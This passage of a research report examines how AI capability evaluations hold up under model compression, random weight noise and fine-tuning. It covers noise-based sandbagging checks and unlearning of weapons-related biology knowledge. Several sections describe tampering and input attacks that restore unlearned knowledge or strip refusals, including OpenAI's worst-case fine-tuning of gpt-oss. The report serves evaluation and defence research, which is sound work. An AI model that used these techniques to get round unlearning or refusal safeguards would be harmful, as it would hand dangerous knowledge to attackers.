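Similar confusion arose in 2026 over Claude Mythos Preview. AISI had tested an early checkpoint but did not mention this in its April post. According to The Decoder, the newer checkpoint that AISI described in May was the one Anthropic had given to its partners, and Epoch AI dates that release to 7 April. The published score of 3 in 10 was therefore already out of date for the people using the model. Epoch AI attributes part of the public argument over whether Mythos Preview was better than GPT-5.5 to the same confusion, since some published benchmarks had tested the early checkpoint. People who saw little difference between the two models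 may have been right about that version.

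## Do scores survive compression and small random changes to the weights?

A company that hosts a model can cut its costs by compressing it. Quantization stores the weights with fewer digits, and pruning sets some of them to zero. If a customer is using a compressed copy, the regulator needs to know whether the result of 12 solved exercises still applies to it. Companies don't sell models with random noise added to the weights, but researchers add noise to see how much a score depends on the exact weights, because they can make thousands of slightly different variants with little compute. Noise usually lowers scores but sometimes raises them. When scores rise, people ask whether the original model already had the ability.

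### A rule for what remains

In *Language model capabilities fail in a shared, predictable order under compression*, Wang and Bagci (2026) damaged eight open-weight models, ranging from 1.5 to 32 billion weights, in seven ways. Four were random: adding noise to the weights, setting random weights to zero, silencing random neurons and removing random layers. The other three were the established compression methods Wanda and SparseGPT, which prune a model, and GPTQ, which quantizes it. These three use sample text to minimize the harm from compression, so they might well have preserved different abilities than random damage does.

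The models answered short questions from 16 tasks, such as adding two-digit numbers, naming capital cities and answering school science questions. Each task came in four formats: choosing among options, writing the answer alone, writing it inside a template in the data format JSON, or writing it twice. Wang and Bagci increased each kind of damage in steps, which gave more than 1,100 damaged versions. They preregistered their main predictions, recording them with pass marks before running the tests. They made some later predictions after collecting the models' answers but before doing the relevant analysis.

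Guessing complicates any comparison between tasks, because a ruined model still gets a quarter of four-option questions right. Wang and Bagci therefore measured how much of the score above chance remained. If a is the damaged model's accuracy, a₀ the intact model's and κ the accuracy expected from guessing, the remaining score is

$$c=\frac{a-\kappa}{a_0-\kappa}$$

A model that falls from 85% to 55% on four-option questions has kept half its score on this measure. They then fitted one rule to all the tasks:

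$$c\approx e^{-n h}$$

Here h is the strength of the damage, which is the same for every task. Each task has its own fragility, n, which doesn't change with h. At h = 0.7, a task with n = 0.5 keeps 70% of its score and a task with n = 2 keeps 25%. The average, 48%, is more than 20 percentage points from both. Depending on the model and the kind of damage, the rule explained between 70% and 95% of the variation in how much the tasks' scores fell.

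Under this rule, two kinds of damage make tasks fail in the same order if the tasks' fragilities agree. Within a model, fragilities under two kinds of random damage agreed closely, with a median correlation of 0.90. The median was still 0.73 after Wang and Bagci removed the four most extreme tasks, which could have produced the agreement by themselves. Fragilities under compression also agreed with those under random damage in the same model, with a median correlation of 0.875.

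Careful compression does much less harm than crude compression. Wang and Bagci removed half the weights of one Qwen model. Its perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, rose by 30% when they used a pruning method called Wanda, and more than a hundredfold when they simply removed the smallest weights. But the method seems to have much less effect on which short-answer abilities a model loses first than on how fast it declines.

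### What fails first

The best predictor of a task's fragility was its answer margin in the intact model. A question's margin is the log-probability the model gives the correct answer minus the log-probability it gives the wrong answer it rates most likely, and a task's margin is the average over its questions. Tasks with smaller margins failed earlier in every model, and the margin explained a median of 63% of the variation in fragility between tasks. Accuracy was a weaker predictor in six of the seven models where the two were compared. This makes sense because a model can be equally accurate on two tasks but much closer to a mistake on one of them.

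A short argument connects the margin to the fitted rule. Suppose that damage adds a random error of typical size s to the gap between the right answer and the wrong one. The model still answers correctly if its margin μ is larger than the error, so the remaining score depends only on the ratio μ/s. If the remaining score is also e raised to the power −nh, with n depending on the task and h on the damage, then both must be power laws:

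$$n\propto\mu^{-\beta},\qquad h\propto s^{\beta}$$

The median estimate of β across the models was 1.95. If β is 2, doubling the margin divides the fragility by four, so the task with n = 0.5 in the example would have twice the margin of the task with n = 2. An evaluator can measure margins before anyone compresses the model, but only with access to the model's output probabilities, which outside testers of commercial models may not have.

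Within a task, damaged models lost the facts with rare answers first. Wang and Bagci counted how often each country and its capital occur together in a large public collection of training text. Among capitals that the intact model knew, those in more common pairs survived more damage, with a median correlation of 0.42. In a control task, where the model only had to look up a code in its prompt, the frequency of the answer had little effect. A compressed model therefore tends to keep common knowledge and lose rare knowledge. Knowledge useful for building weapons may also be rare in training text, but the study did not test any.

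The required format mattered even more than the task. Compared with choosing an answer from a list, writing the answer was 1.4 times as fragile under compression, writing it in JSON was 2.1 times as fragile, and writing it twice was 6.5 times as fragile. Much of this difference came from formatting errors. At intermediate damage, 83% of the errors in the write-it-twice format broke the template, and 79% of those answers still contained the correct one. A scoring rule that requires an exact format would count these as lost abilities. If a compressed model gets worse at calling tools, evaluators should therefore check whether it still picks the right tool and settings.

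### Forecasting a compressed model's scores

Since the order is largely shared, Wang and Bagci could forecast what a compressed model would score on tasks they had not yet tested on it. They measured the fragility n of every task under random damage, then tested the compressed model on only four tasks to estimate h. The forecast accuracy for any other task is

$$\kappa+(a_0-\kappa)\,e^{-n\hat h}$$

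where ĥ is the estimate. If ĥ is 0.7, a four-option task with n = 1 on which the intact model scored 85% should come out at about 55%.

Over the 12 remaining tasks, these forecasts had a median error of 11 to 12 percentage points, compared with 20 to 21 points for a forecast that every task would lose the same fraction of its score. Forecasts based on fragilities measured in other families of models were almost as accurate as those based on the model's own, so a developer might not need to damage its own model first. The error exceeded the preregistered target of 10 points, but two runs of the same random damage at the same strength also differed by about 12 points, so there may be little room for improvement. Forecasts this accurate can show which abilities to retest, but not whether a model that scored 45% will stay above a threshold of 40%.

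Quantization is a standard way to compress a model, but the results for one quantization technique, GPTQ, limit how far anyone can rely on the method. Under GPTQ, the order of failure matched the same model's order under random damage but did not transfer between models. The median correlation between models was 0.095, compared with more than 0.92 for each pruning method, although the GPTQ figure comes from only six pairs of models.

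The order also did not hold for long-form tasks, which required the model to reason step by step, write code, follow detailed instructions or call functions. Only 10 of 16 task-model combinations (62.5%) kept their position in the order, short of the 75% that Wang and Bagci had required. Multi-step reasoning became more fragile under pruning. The 40 security exercises require tools and many steps, so they are more like these tasks than like the task of naming capitals, and the forecast does not cover them.

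Much of the evidence also comes from heavier damage than a company would probably accept in a product. When a model kept at least 85% of its ability, the correlation between forecast and actual losses was 0.55 to 0.65. The models were small by current standards. Within the Qwen family, agreement between the kinds of random damage fell from 0.96 to 0.76 as the models grew from 1.5 to 14 billion weights, then rose to 0.84 at 32 billion, so it is unclear what happens in much larger models.

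A customer could easily miss the losses, because the damaged models still wrote fluent answers in the requested form and their confidence fell more slowly than their accuracy. Wang and Bagci tried three warning signs that need no answer key, such as a rise in broken templates, but none reliably predicted how much a new model had lost. Measuring the loss therefore requires retesting the compressed model on questions with known answers.

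### Why studies of quantized models disagree

Other researchers have reached conflicting conclusions about what compression removes. Von Rad and colleagues (2026) found in *UniComp* that compression preserved knowledge but worsened reasoning and instruction-following. Jaiswal and colleagues had earlier found that pruning damaged models' recall of facts before their ability to use information in the prompt. Yuan Wu and colleagues (2026) compared eleven compression methods and found that models kept their knowledge of obscure people and things better than their knowledge of popular ones.

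Wang and Bagci attribute much of this disagreement to scoring. Researchers often compare a task with written answers, where guessing scores nothing, with a multiple-choice task, where it scores 25% to 50%. Wang and Bagci recalculated 13 published rankings of tasks by fragility, correcting for chance or comparing tasks only within one format. In nine of them, the gap between tasks shrank, vanished or reversed. They attribute the result about obscure subjects to how that study chose and grouped its facts. It included facts the intact models had never learned, and it grouped facts by how well known the subject of the question was, whereas only the frequency of the answer mattered in Wang and Bagci's own data.

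Liu and colleagues (2025) found that quantized reasoning models failed first on harder mathematics, and this finding survived Wang and Bagci's check. It fits the idea that a model loses its least secure abilities first. Wang and Bagci also recalculated results from Li and colleagues (2024), who stored each weight in only three bits. On school mathematics problems, the loss shrank with model size, from 42% of the score for a model with 7 billion weights to 34% for one with 13 billion and 14% for one with 70 billion. A test of a small quantized model may therefore exaggerate what quantization would do to a large one.

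All these results concern drops in score, but random changes to the weights sometimes make a model better at a task. A regulator who knows that the intact model scores below the threshold therefore can't assume that every compressed or randomly altered copy does too.

### Better variants near the original

In *Neural Thickets*, Gan and Isola (2026) made variants of a model by adding an independent random number to every weight:

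$$\theta'=\theta+\sigma\varepsilon$$

Here θ stands for the original weights, ε for random numbers drawn from a standard bell curve, and σ for the size of the change, which was 0.005 in their survey of models of different sizes. They measured the share of variants that did at least as well as the original. For the Qwen2.5 model with half a billion weights, 0% of variants did so on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and 8% did so on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. For the model with 32 billion weights, the shares were 64% and 60%. They call a neighbourhood full of improved variants a thicket.

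These shares are less striking than they look, because about half of all variants would match or beat the original if noise turned as many wrong answers right as right answers wrong. The shares may rise with model size partly because the same amount of noise does less harm to a larger model. But Gan and Isola also counted the variants that beat the original by a given margin, such as 5 points, and that share rose with size too.

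Gan and Isola suggest that small random changes to a model's weights produce specialists because the model was trained on varied material. Variants that improved most on one task often became worse at others, and this specialisation also increased with model size. To study the cause, they trained a small network to continue curves. After training on many types of curve, random changes made the network continue a line in many different ways, and some variants fitted a straight line better than the original did. Random changes to an untrained network produced no good variants, and they could not improve a network trained only on straight lines, which already continued them almost perfectly. Gan and Isola say they have not fully explained why the same thing happens in large language models.

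To combine the improved variants into a better system, the researchers made 5,000 variants, scored each on 200 training problems, and had the best 50 vote on the answer to each question in a separate test set. With this method, Llama 3.1 8B rose from 10.8% to 63.6% on Countdown, and Qwen2.5 3B rose from 79.8% to 87.1% on GSM8K.

Some of the gain again came from formatting. On GSM8K, the voting variants of Qwen2.5 3B scored 86.7% under a strict rule about where to write the answer. Of this, 19.0 points came from problems the original model had solved but answered in the wrong format, and 12.3 points came from problems it had got wrong.

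Gan and Isola doubt that the original models were sandbagging, which is what Tice and colleagues use noise to detect. Gan and Isola's method also improved a base model from the OLMo 3 family, whose public training data and methods include no deliberate training to underperform. This is another reason not to treat a higher score under noise as proof that a model was holding back.

### The luckiest of a thousand variants

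Someone who makes many variants and keeps the best will see an improvement even if noise does nothing useful. Suppose that 1,000 variants all have a true accuracy of 50% and each attempts 200 tasks. The standard deviation of a variant's score is

$$100\times\sqrt{\frac{0.5\times0.5}{200}}\approx3.5$$

percentage points. The highest of 1,000 independent draws from a bell curve lies, on average, about 3.2 standard deviations above the mean. The best variant would therefore appear more than 11 points better than the others by luck alone. With 5,000 variants, the expected advantage is about 13 points.

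Real variants of one model make many of the same mistakes, so luck gives the best-scoring variant a smaller advantage than it would if their errors were independent. If the correlation between two variants' results on a task were 0.75, the spread caused by luck would halve, and the best of 1,000 would look nearly 6 points better. Nobody knows this correlation in advance, so the simplest remedy is to retest the chosen variant on fresh tasks, as in AISI's elicitation protocol. Gan and Isola did this, so luck in the selection did not inflate their reported gains.

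*Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations* (Dufour, Gardès and colleagues, 2026) gives a real example of how much an apparent gain can shrink. The paper repeats the search on Countdown with the instruction-tuned OLMo 3 model with 7 billion weights. The best single variant beat the original by 11 points on the 200 problems used to select it, but by only 2.4 points on new ones. In a further check on 200 new problems, selected variants averaged 69.7%, random variants 69.4% and the original 67.7%, which suggests that selection had found almost nothing beyond luck. Yet 50 selected variants voting together scored about 91%, so nearly all of the improvement must have come from the vote.

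Suppose an evaluator in the invented test made 1,000 noisy copies of the model and found one that solved 20 of the 40 exercises, compared with the original's 12. The evaluator would have learned very little, because if errors were independent, the best of 1,000 copies, each as capable as the original, would typically solve 21 or 22 by chance.

### Changing only the output scores

If voting does most of the work, the variants may not need different weights. Dufour and colleagues first confined the noise to one block of layers and found that this still produced much of the gain. They then left every weight alone and changed only the scores that the model gives to possible next tokens. To make a variant, they drew one random number for each token in the vocabulary and added it to that token's score at every step and for every question. If P(v) is the original probability of token v, the new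 probability is

$$P'(v)\ \propto\ P(v)\,e^{\sigma\varepsilon_v}$$

One variant might be slightly more likely to write "so" than "therefore" throughout, which can change how it reasons. The random numbers added to the weights are the same for every question, so they cannot contain the answers to new problems.

Dufour and colleagues selected and combined these variants as Gan and Isola had done. They also tried a still simpler method, in which the original model answers 50 times with the usual randomness and the commonest answer wins. Some of their results, in per cent, were as follows:

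| Model and task | Original | Noise in weights | Changed output scores | Ordinary sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 7B, Countdown | 66.6 | 91.8 | 91.6 | 92.0 |
| OLMo 3 7B, competition mathematics | 51.0 | 70.0 | 72.7 | 67.3 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, Countdown | 12.5 | 33.2 | 40.4 | 24.9 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, classifying chemical reactions | 6.3 | 31.9 | 31.9 | 2.5 |

In 22 of 28 combinations of model and task, adding noise to the weights and changing the output scores did not differ significantly in performance. Each method was significantly better in three of the other six. For the stronger model, ordinary sampling was often about as good as either method. The weaker model did better when the researchers first removed unreliable variants. Ordinary sampling does not allow this because its randomness is new each time.

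In the last row of the table, the score rose fivefold to 31.9%, but always naming the most common type of reaction gives the same score. Selection had apparently favoured variants that gave this one answer to almost every question, so the increase was not evidence of skill in chemistry. A new test set would not expose the problem, because giving the same answer would raise the score there too. The evaluator has to compare the score with that of a constant answer.

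A plausible explanation for the similarity between the two methods is that a small change in the weights affects the answer by shifting the output scores roughly in proportion to the size of the change. Using this approximation, Dufour and colleagues correctly predicted 89.7% of the cases in which noise changed the model's highest-scoring next token. The approximation gets worse as the noise gets stronger. Dufour and colleagues' language experiments also stopped at 7 billion weights, whereas Gan and Isola found the densest thickets at 32 billion. Dufour and colleagues accept that useful specialists may exist near the original weights, but argue that the reported gains don't require them.

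### How wide a target noise has to hit

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *On Potentiality and Actuality of Foundation Models*, offer another explanation for why noise sometimes helps. They argue that a trained model already has many abilities that it does not normally show, and that a simple change to its internal activity can bring them out. For each layer, they learn one list of numbers from examples, then add that same list to the layer's activity for every input. Across 18 models and 17 tasks, this raised average accuracy from 62.0% to 74.6%, about the same as a standard fine-tuning method that can treat each input differently.

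Many different pushes can produce the same behaviour. Gröger and colleagues varied the strength and direction of a learned push to measure how far it could change and still work. They tested nine behaviours, such as answering in French, using bullet points or copying the input. In the median case, at least half the gain remained when the push had between 0.61 and 1.86 times its original strength, or when they turned its direction by up to 50 degrees. They call the set of pushes that work a region. Some behaviours have wider regions than others, and according to them, random noise succeeds when it happens to push the model into a wide one.

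To test this, they made 300 noisy variants of each model at each of several noise strengths, chose the best 20 on a small set of items and retested those on 64 new ones. A variant counted as an expert if it gained at least 10 points and still wrote fluently. The search found no experts in the quarter of cases with the narrowest regions, and at least one expert in 17% of cases in the quarter with the widest. Across the eight models in which the search found any experts, the correlation between the width of a region and the share of experts was 0.43.

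This supports the account but leaves much unexplained, since even wide regions usually yielded nothing. The behaviours were also mostly matters of style or simple rules, not the difficult skills that worry a regulator. On GSM8K, the search found experts in 12 of the 18 models, and on average a fifth of the retested variants qualified. Some of these probably qualified by luck. If a model solves half the problems, an equally good variant with independent errors would score at least 10 points higher on 64 items about one time in eight.

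### Did the original model have the ability?

The three explanations have different implications for the original model. If Gan and Isola are right that noise finds specialists, the improved variant has different weights and is therefore a different model on Harding and Sharadin's definition. Its success would show that the original is very close to a model with the ability, not that the original has it. A claim that the original lacks the ability might still be true, but it would not hold for every model with slightly different weights.

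Dufour and colleagues' result supports a stronger conclusion about the original model. Adding numbers to the output scores changes only how the next token is picked, which by the same definition is a test condition and not part of the model. If the frozen model then solves problems it had failed before, and neither a constant answer nor a corrected format explains the gain, the original model could already solve them and the first test didn't elicit that ability. This conclusion is stronger still for tasks where ordinary sampling does as well, because sampling and voting are standard elicitation methods.

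Gröger and colleagues draw the same conclusion from their push. They reason that since the push is identical for every input, the unchanged model must determine how the answers differ. But one of their own experiments shows that a fixed push can supply new information. They trained pushes on an arbitrary letter cipher and an arbitrary table of words, neither of which the model could have learned earlier, and the pushes produced the right answer about 80% and 86% of the time. Gröger and colleagues reply that the push stores the table while the original model supplies the ability to use one. This seems right, but it means that success with a push does not by itself show that the original model had everything the task needs. For example, a push that stored a few missing facts about a piece of software could turn a failure on a security exercise into a success.

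Their test for an ability's absence is more useful to an evaluator, because it examines the model before anyone changes it. They invented six rules for assigning lists of made-up words to one of three answers, and trained a simple classifier to read the correct answer from the unmodified model's internal activity. For three rules, such as one based on the number of words, the classifier was right 77% to 100% of the time, and a push could make the model follow the rule. For the other three, such as one based on the number of vowels, both the classifier and the push stayed close to the one-in-three rate of guessing. This pattern held in all 24 combinations of rule and model. Standard fine-tuning raised accuracy on the vowel rule to as much as 55% in one model, so training could add some of what was missing. But these were toy rules, and nobody has shown that a similar classifier could detect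 the ability to attack a computer network.

An evaluator who finds an improved variant can narrow down the explanation with little extra work by giving the original model the same number of attempts with ordinary sampling. If the original does as well on fresh tasks, the finding applies to every copy of the model, including one that customers can reach only through a chat window. If only the variants with changed weights succeed, the finding applies only to people who have the weights. The search is not demanding for them, because scoring 5,000 variants on 200 problems takes a million answers and no training, but they need problems whose answers they can check.

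## What does a little further training show about hidden abilities?

Training moves a model's weights in a chosen direction, rather than at random as adding noise does. Each step adjusts the weights slightly to make a small batch of examples more likely. If a few steps raise the model's score a lot, the model was already close to having the ability when it was tested, and its low score reflected how it usually responded more than what it knew.

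This inference relies on the fact that a few examples cannot teach much. Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, describe an experiment by Łucki and colleagues on a model trained to forget hazardous biology. That training had lowered its accuracy on a multiple-choice test from 64.4% to 29.9%. After further training on five examples, none from the material it was meant to forget, its accuracy rose to 62.4%. The test has nearly 1,300 questions, so the model gained about 400 correct answers, far more than five examples could have contained.

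### Models trained to forget

Unlearning is training meant to remove particular knowledge from a model. It appeals to developers who publish a model's weights, because they cannot filter what people ask the model afterwards, and refusal training leaves the knowledge in place for anyone who gets past the refusal.

Researchers often measure unlearning with WMDP-Bio, a set of four-option questions on biology that is harmless in itself but related to weapons. A model that has forgotten the subject should score about 0.25, the same as guessing.

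Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, tested 65 unlearned versions of Meta's Llama 3 8B. They saved eight checkpoints from each of eight unlearning methods and added one model that another team had published. They tried to recover the unlearned knowledge with eleven attacks. Five changed only the input, for instance by adding text found through automated search. The other six, which they call tampering attacks, altered the model itself: two disturbed its internal activity, one pruned its weights and three fine-tuned it. Each attack had to use the same change for every question, which made it harder for the attack itself to supply the answers.

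These are the results for the original model and for the best checkpoint from four of the methods:

| Unlearning method | Score after unlearning | After best input attack | After best tampering attack | Quality of conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.78 |
| Representation Rerouting | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.66 | 0.76 |
| Erasure of Language Memory | 0.24 | 0.38 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
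| RMU | 0.26 | 0.34 | 0.57 | 0.68 |
| TAR | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.36 | 0.12 |

Tampering brought back nearly all the knowledge that Representation Rerouting appeared to have removed when the model was tested only with prompts. Fine-tuning was especially effective. No fine-tuning attack took more than 16 steps, and a single step raised the score by more than 25 points for six of the eight methods.

TAR, which its designers built to withstand fine-tuning, mostly did so, but the resulting model often struggled to write fluently. Che and colleagues' overall score for unlearning takes account of such damage:

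$$\frac{\text{fall in biology score}-\text{fall in general ability}}{\text{original biology score}-\text{score from guessing}}$$

The unlearning score is the drop in the biology score minus the drop in general ability, divided by 0.45. Perfect unlearning would score 1. Representation Rerouting lowered the biology score by 0.44 and general ability by 0.01, so it scores 0.96. TAR lowered them by 0.42 and 0.38, so it scores 0.09. Representation Rerouting had the best score, but a few steps of training could undo it.

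Studies of what happens inside unlearned models suggest why. *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) compares a model's internal activity on the same inputs before and after unlearning. The activity barely changed in the first two-thirds of the layers and diverged sharply only in the later ones, which suggests that unlearning had mainly changed how the model turns its knowledge into an answer. Other methods may work differently. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026), which covers 12 methods and four models, finds that methods with similar effects on a model's answers can change its weights in very different ways, so a low score after unlearning does not show which kind of change has taken place.

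### Predicting one attack from another

Fine-tuning may also help evaluate models whose weights stay secret. Outsiders can attack such a model only through its input, and nobody can try every input. Che and colleagues therefore asked whether the results of tampering, such as fine-tuning, predict how well input attacks will work.

Che and colleagues arranged their results in a table with a row for each model, a column for each attack, and the rise in the biology score in each cell. They then used principal component analysis, which looks for a few combinations of columns that reproduce most of the differences between rows. Three combinations accounted for 89% of the variation across the eleven attacks, so a model's results on a few attacks largely predict its results on the others. Che and colleagues suggest that the attacks exploit related mechanisms. However, all 65 models derive from one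 original and nearly all come from eight training runs, so the pattern may instead arise because the models don't differ from one another in many ways.

For 64 of the 65 models, the better of two fine-tuning attacks recovered at least as much as the best of five input attacks. AISI then tried an input attack it had kept secret from most of the team, and fine-tuning did at least as well on 60 of the 65. A developer can therefore use fine-tuning to make a cautious estimate of what prompts could extract, which failed prompts alone cannot provide. The estimate can still be too low, since AISI's attack beat fine-tuning on five models.

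Milder changes, such as pruning or fine-tuning on unrelated text, better predicted which models would be most vulnerable to input attacks. But adding tampering results to the results of other input attacks improved predictions of the worst case only modestly, raising the correlation from 0.77 to 0.83 with four predictors.

### Does any defence hold?

According to a review by Casper and colleagues, researchers who propose defences against tampering often report that their defences withstand thousands or tens of thousands of training steps. When other teams attack the same kinds of defence, the best last only several hundred steps. One reason for the gap is that an attack may fail because the tester chose poor training settings, just as a prompt may fail because it is badly worded.

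To reduce this problem, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *TamperBench*, ran nine tampering attacks on 21 open-weight models, using 40 trials to search for the best settings for each pair of attack and model. They tested whether the models would still refuse harmful requests, not whether they could recover forgotten knowledge. Their score, from 0 to 1, reflects whether the model complied and how specific and convincing its answers were. They counted an attack only if the model's score on MMLU-Pro, a test of general capability, fell by no more than a tenth. Without this limit, one attack reduced Qwen3-8B's MMLU-Pro score from 59% to 18%. A model this damaged might comply with a dangerous request but be unable to help.

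At least one attack raised the harmfulness score of each of the 21 models above 0.74, including five with added defences. TAR lowered the worst result by 0.12 compared with the undefended model, but the model with TAR scored about 18% on MMLU-Pro even before the attacks, compared with 45% for the undefended model. Hossain and colleagues themselves applied seven defences to three models, and none of the defences withstood full-strength attacks. Some did better against a weakened attack with at most 64 steps and few harmful examples. With tuned settings, a defence called Booster cut Qwen3-8B's harmfulness score after this attack from 0.56 to 0.07.

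Most of these models had 8 billion weights or fewer. In a preliminary test, versions of Qwen and Llama with 32 and 70 billion weights were about as easy to alter, so size alone does not seem to protect a model. Keeping the dangerous material out of a model's training has had more success, but *TamperBench* does not test models trained that way.

### Revealing an ability or teaching it

Feng and colleagues object that training may teach a model the knowledge it seems to recover. They fine-tuned Phi-1.5, a small model, on multiple-choice questions about fictional authors. The dataset was created after the model's release, so the model could not have known anything about these authors, yet training on some of the questions significantly improved its answers to the others. They conclude that the questions share patterns that a model can learn without knowing the facts. There were ten questions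 about each author, so if the same authors appeared in both the training and test questions, the model may also have learned some of the facts.

They argue that a prompt can smuggle in answers too. Łucki and colleagues found a string of 100 tokens that raised an unlearned model's accuracy on WMDP-Bio to nearly 55% when they put it before each question. The model's vocabulary had about 32,000 tokens, so the string could hold about 1,500 bits of information:

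$$100\times\log_2 32{,}000\approx 1{,}500$$

Storing the answers to 55% of 1,300 four-option questions takes about 1,430 bits. The string was long enough to hold them, but the search for it used fewer than ten questions, and it is hard to see how the answers to the rest could have got into it.

Their evidence on answer formats is stronger. With such a string, a model scored 53.9% when choosing a letter but 26.3% when writing the answer. Fine-tuning also restored letter-choice accuracy more fully than the probability of the correct answer's text, particularly after one of the two unlearning methods. Some apparent recoveries may therefore reflect skill at multiple-choice tests. WMDP-Bio is vulnerable to this because always choosing the longest answer scores 46%. That shortcut alone could not explain the recovery to 0.66 in Che and colleagues' test, but it could explain much of a smaller recovery.

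### Training on some facts and testing on others

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, designed a test to separate the two explanations. Suppose the question is whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 or 1949. If unlearning has removed the answer, the remaining weights should give no clue to which year is right. With Y for the answer and U(θ) for the weights after unlearning, the information they share should be zero:

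$$I\big(U(\theta);Y\big)=0$$

Nobody can calculate this directly for a large model. Deeb and Roger instead took sets of facts that a model could not infer from one another, such as the years of unrelated events. They made a model unlearn all of them, retrained it on four-fifths and tested it on the rest. Since the retraining did not include the tested facts, any that the model recovered must have remained in its weights. They reported

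$$\text{recovery rate}=\frac{\text{accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining}}{\text{accuracy of the original model after the same retraining}}$$

For knowledge the model had learned in its original training, the recovery rate was at least 88% for all three unlearning methods. This rate somewhat overstates recovery because it does not correct for guessing. If the original model scored 70% on four-option questions, a recovery rate of 88% would mean a score of about 62%, which is 81% of the original's margin above chance, so most of the knowledge would still have come back. In one test on the years of events, the retrained model's accuracy stayed high even after Deeb and Roger made the unlearning so strong that the model's accuracy on other subjects fell to 25%.

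The researchers checked their method with randomly generated birthdays. After retraining, a model that had never seen the birthdays reached at most 31.2% accuracy on the held-out ones, not far above the 25% expected from guessing, so in this case retraining taught it almost nothing about the tested facts. They also built a model to hide birthdays by storing the facts in the first half of its layers and training only the second half to suppress them. Retraining raised its accuracy on the hidden birthdays from 35% to 83%, which showed that the method could find hidden knowledge.

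The method recovered much less when Deeb and Roger taught the model birthdays through ordinary fine-tuning and then applied two of the unlearning methods. The recovery rate was below 35%, little more than guessing would give if the original model answered nearly all the questions correctly. They suspect that fine-tuning adds facts more superficially than the original training does. Researchers who test unlearning on newly taught fictional facts may therefore overestimate how well it works on knowledge from the original training. A failed recovery also doesn't prove that the facts are gone, since each fact might be hidden in a different place in the model.

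This design works for separate facts but not for skills. In the invented test, an evaluator could train the model on 20 of the 40 security exercises and test it on the other 20. If its score rose, the evaluator couldn't tell whether the training had revealed a hidden skill or taught a new one, because finding one flaw is practice for finding another.

### Comparing with a model that never knew

For skills, and for facts that may share patterns, evaluators need to give the same training to a model that never had the ability. They also need to record how both models' scores change with the amount of training. Let a(s) be the suspect model's score after s steps and b(s) the comparison model's. The part of the recovery that training alone does not explain is

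$$a(s)-b(s)$$

Suppose a model suspected of having a hidden ability and a comparison model both start at 25%. If the suspected model reaches 60% after 16 training steps while the comparison model reaches 28%, the training has probably revealed an ability the suspected model already had. If both reach 60% after 10,000 steps, the training may simply have taught them the ability. Deeb and Roger point out that studies of relearning speed usually lack such a baseline, so nobody can tell whether a given number of steps is small.

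In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch. For some of the models, they first removed documents that might contain hazardous biology, about 8% of the documents in the main stage of training. These filtered models did about as well on other subjects as a model trained on all the documents. The researchers also took the unfiltered model and suppressed its biology knowledge with circuit breaking, the technique listed above as Representation Rerouting.

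They then fine-tuned the models on biology papers that contained the missing knowledge. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of this training, or about 300 million tokens, more than ten times as much as models with suppressed knowledge could withstand. Che and colleagues used different models, but 16 steps is so few by comparison that the training in their study probably didn't teach most of the abilities that reappeared.

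O'Brien and colleagues also fine-tuned the models on ordinary Wikipedia text. The model with suppressed knowledge quickly regained it, while the filtered models did not improve. The text therefore did not teach the subject, so the first model must already have had the knowledge. This is the clearest case of further training revealing a hidden ability, and it also means a customer could restore dangerous knowledge by accident.

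The filtered models lacked the facts but still answered well when the prompt contained a passage with the answer. Someone with good reference material might therefore get more help from such a model than its score suggests. Circuit breaking blocked this use of the prompt, but no combination of defences withstood an attack that used both fine-tuning and a helpful passage.

### The worst case for an open-weight model

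For a developer about to publish a model's weights, an ability that an attacker can teach the model at low cost matters as much as one already hidden in it. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI tried to bring out hidden abilities in gpt-oss-120b and teach it new ones before releasing it. The researchers assumed that an attacker would have technical skill and millions of dollars to spend on computing, but could not train such a model from scratch. They removed the model's refusals, then trained it further in biology, with web browsing, and in cybersecurity, with practical exercises.

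They compared the results with those of OpenAI's o3 and three open-weight models (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking). OpenAI had judged o3 to be below the "High" level in its safety framework. In biology, a model at that level can give novices meaningful help to create known threats.

The biology scores rose substantially, partly because the model stopped refusing. On one set of long-form questions, the released gpt-oss model scored zero because it always refused, while the altered model beat the human expert baseline. The altered model still did worse than experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols. It beat o3 on only one of OpenAI's four biology tests, by one point, and did about as well as o3 on tests from the nonprofit SecureBio. On most of the tests, another open-weight model already scored at or near the level of the released gpt-oss.

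In cybersecurity, training a model on 264 exercises raised its score on harder, unseen ones only slightly, within the margin of error. The model had not been refusing these tasks before training, and most of its failures came from general weaknesses such as managing time badly or misusing tools. These results make a large hidden ability less likely, but the researchers used simple scaffolds, and Google's Naptime shows that better ones can raise scores considerably.

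Wallace and colleagues concluded that releasing gpt-oss might add slightly to what open-weight models could do in biology but would not substantially advance it, and OpenAI cites this among its reasons for publishing the weights. They had not fine-tuned the rival open-weight models, so they probably underestimated what those models could do, which would mean that gpt-oss added even less than they estimated. But they may also have underestimated gpt-oss itself, because their training data covered only some of the relevant skills, and an attacker might add knowledge by training the model on the documents that OpenAI had filtered out.

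Comparing a model with existing ones also gives little information about its absolute risk. Wallace and colleagues warn that a series of open-weight releases, each only slightly more capable than the last, could eventually reach a dangerous level.

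## When may a result be carried over to a new version?

Suppose the company in the invented example trains its model a little further and wants to release the new version next month. The old version solved 12 of 40 security exercises, or 30%, and the regulator requires extra safeguards at 40%. The company can repeat the whole assessment, repeat part of it, or argue that the old result still holds.

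Repeating every test for each new version can lead to rushed tests, which can be worse than old ones. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, suggests giving evaluators at least 20 business days for most risks. That is about a month, so a company that updated its model monthly and repeated every test would be testing continuously. Anthropic (2026), on the web page for its safety policy, says it once finished a round of tests three days after its three-month deadline because its teams were improving their elicitation. It then extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed work.

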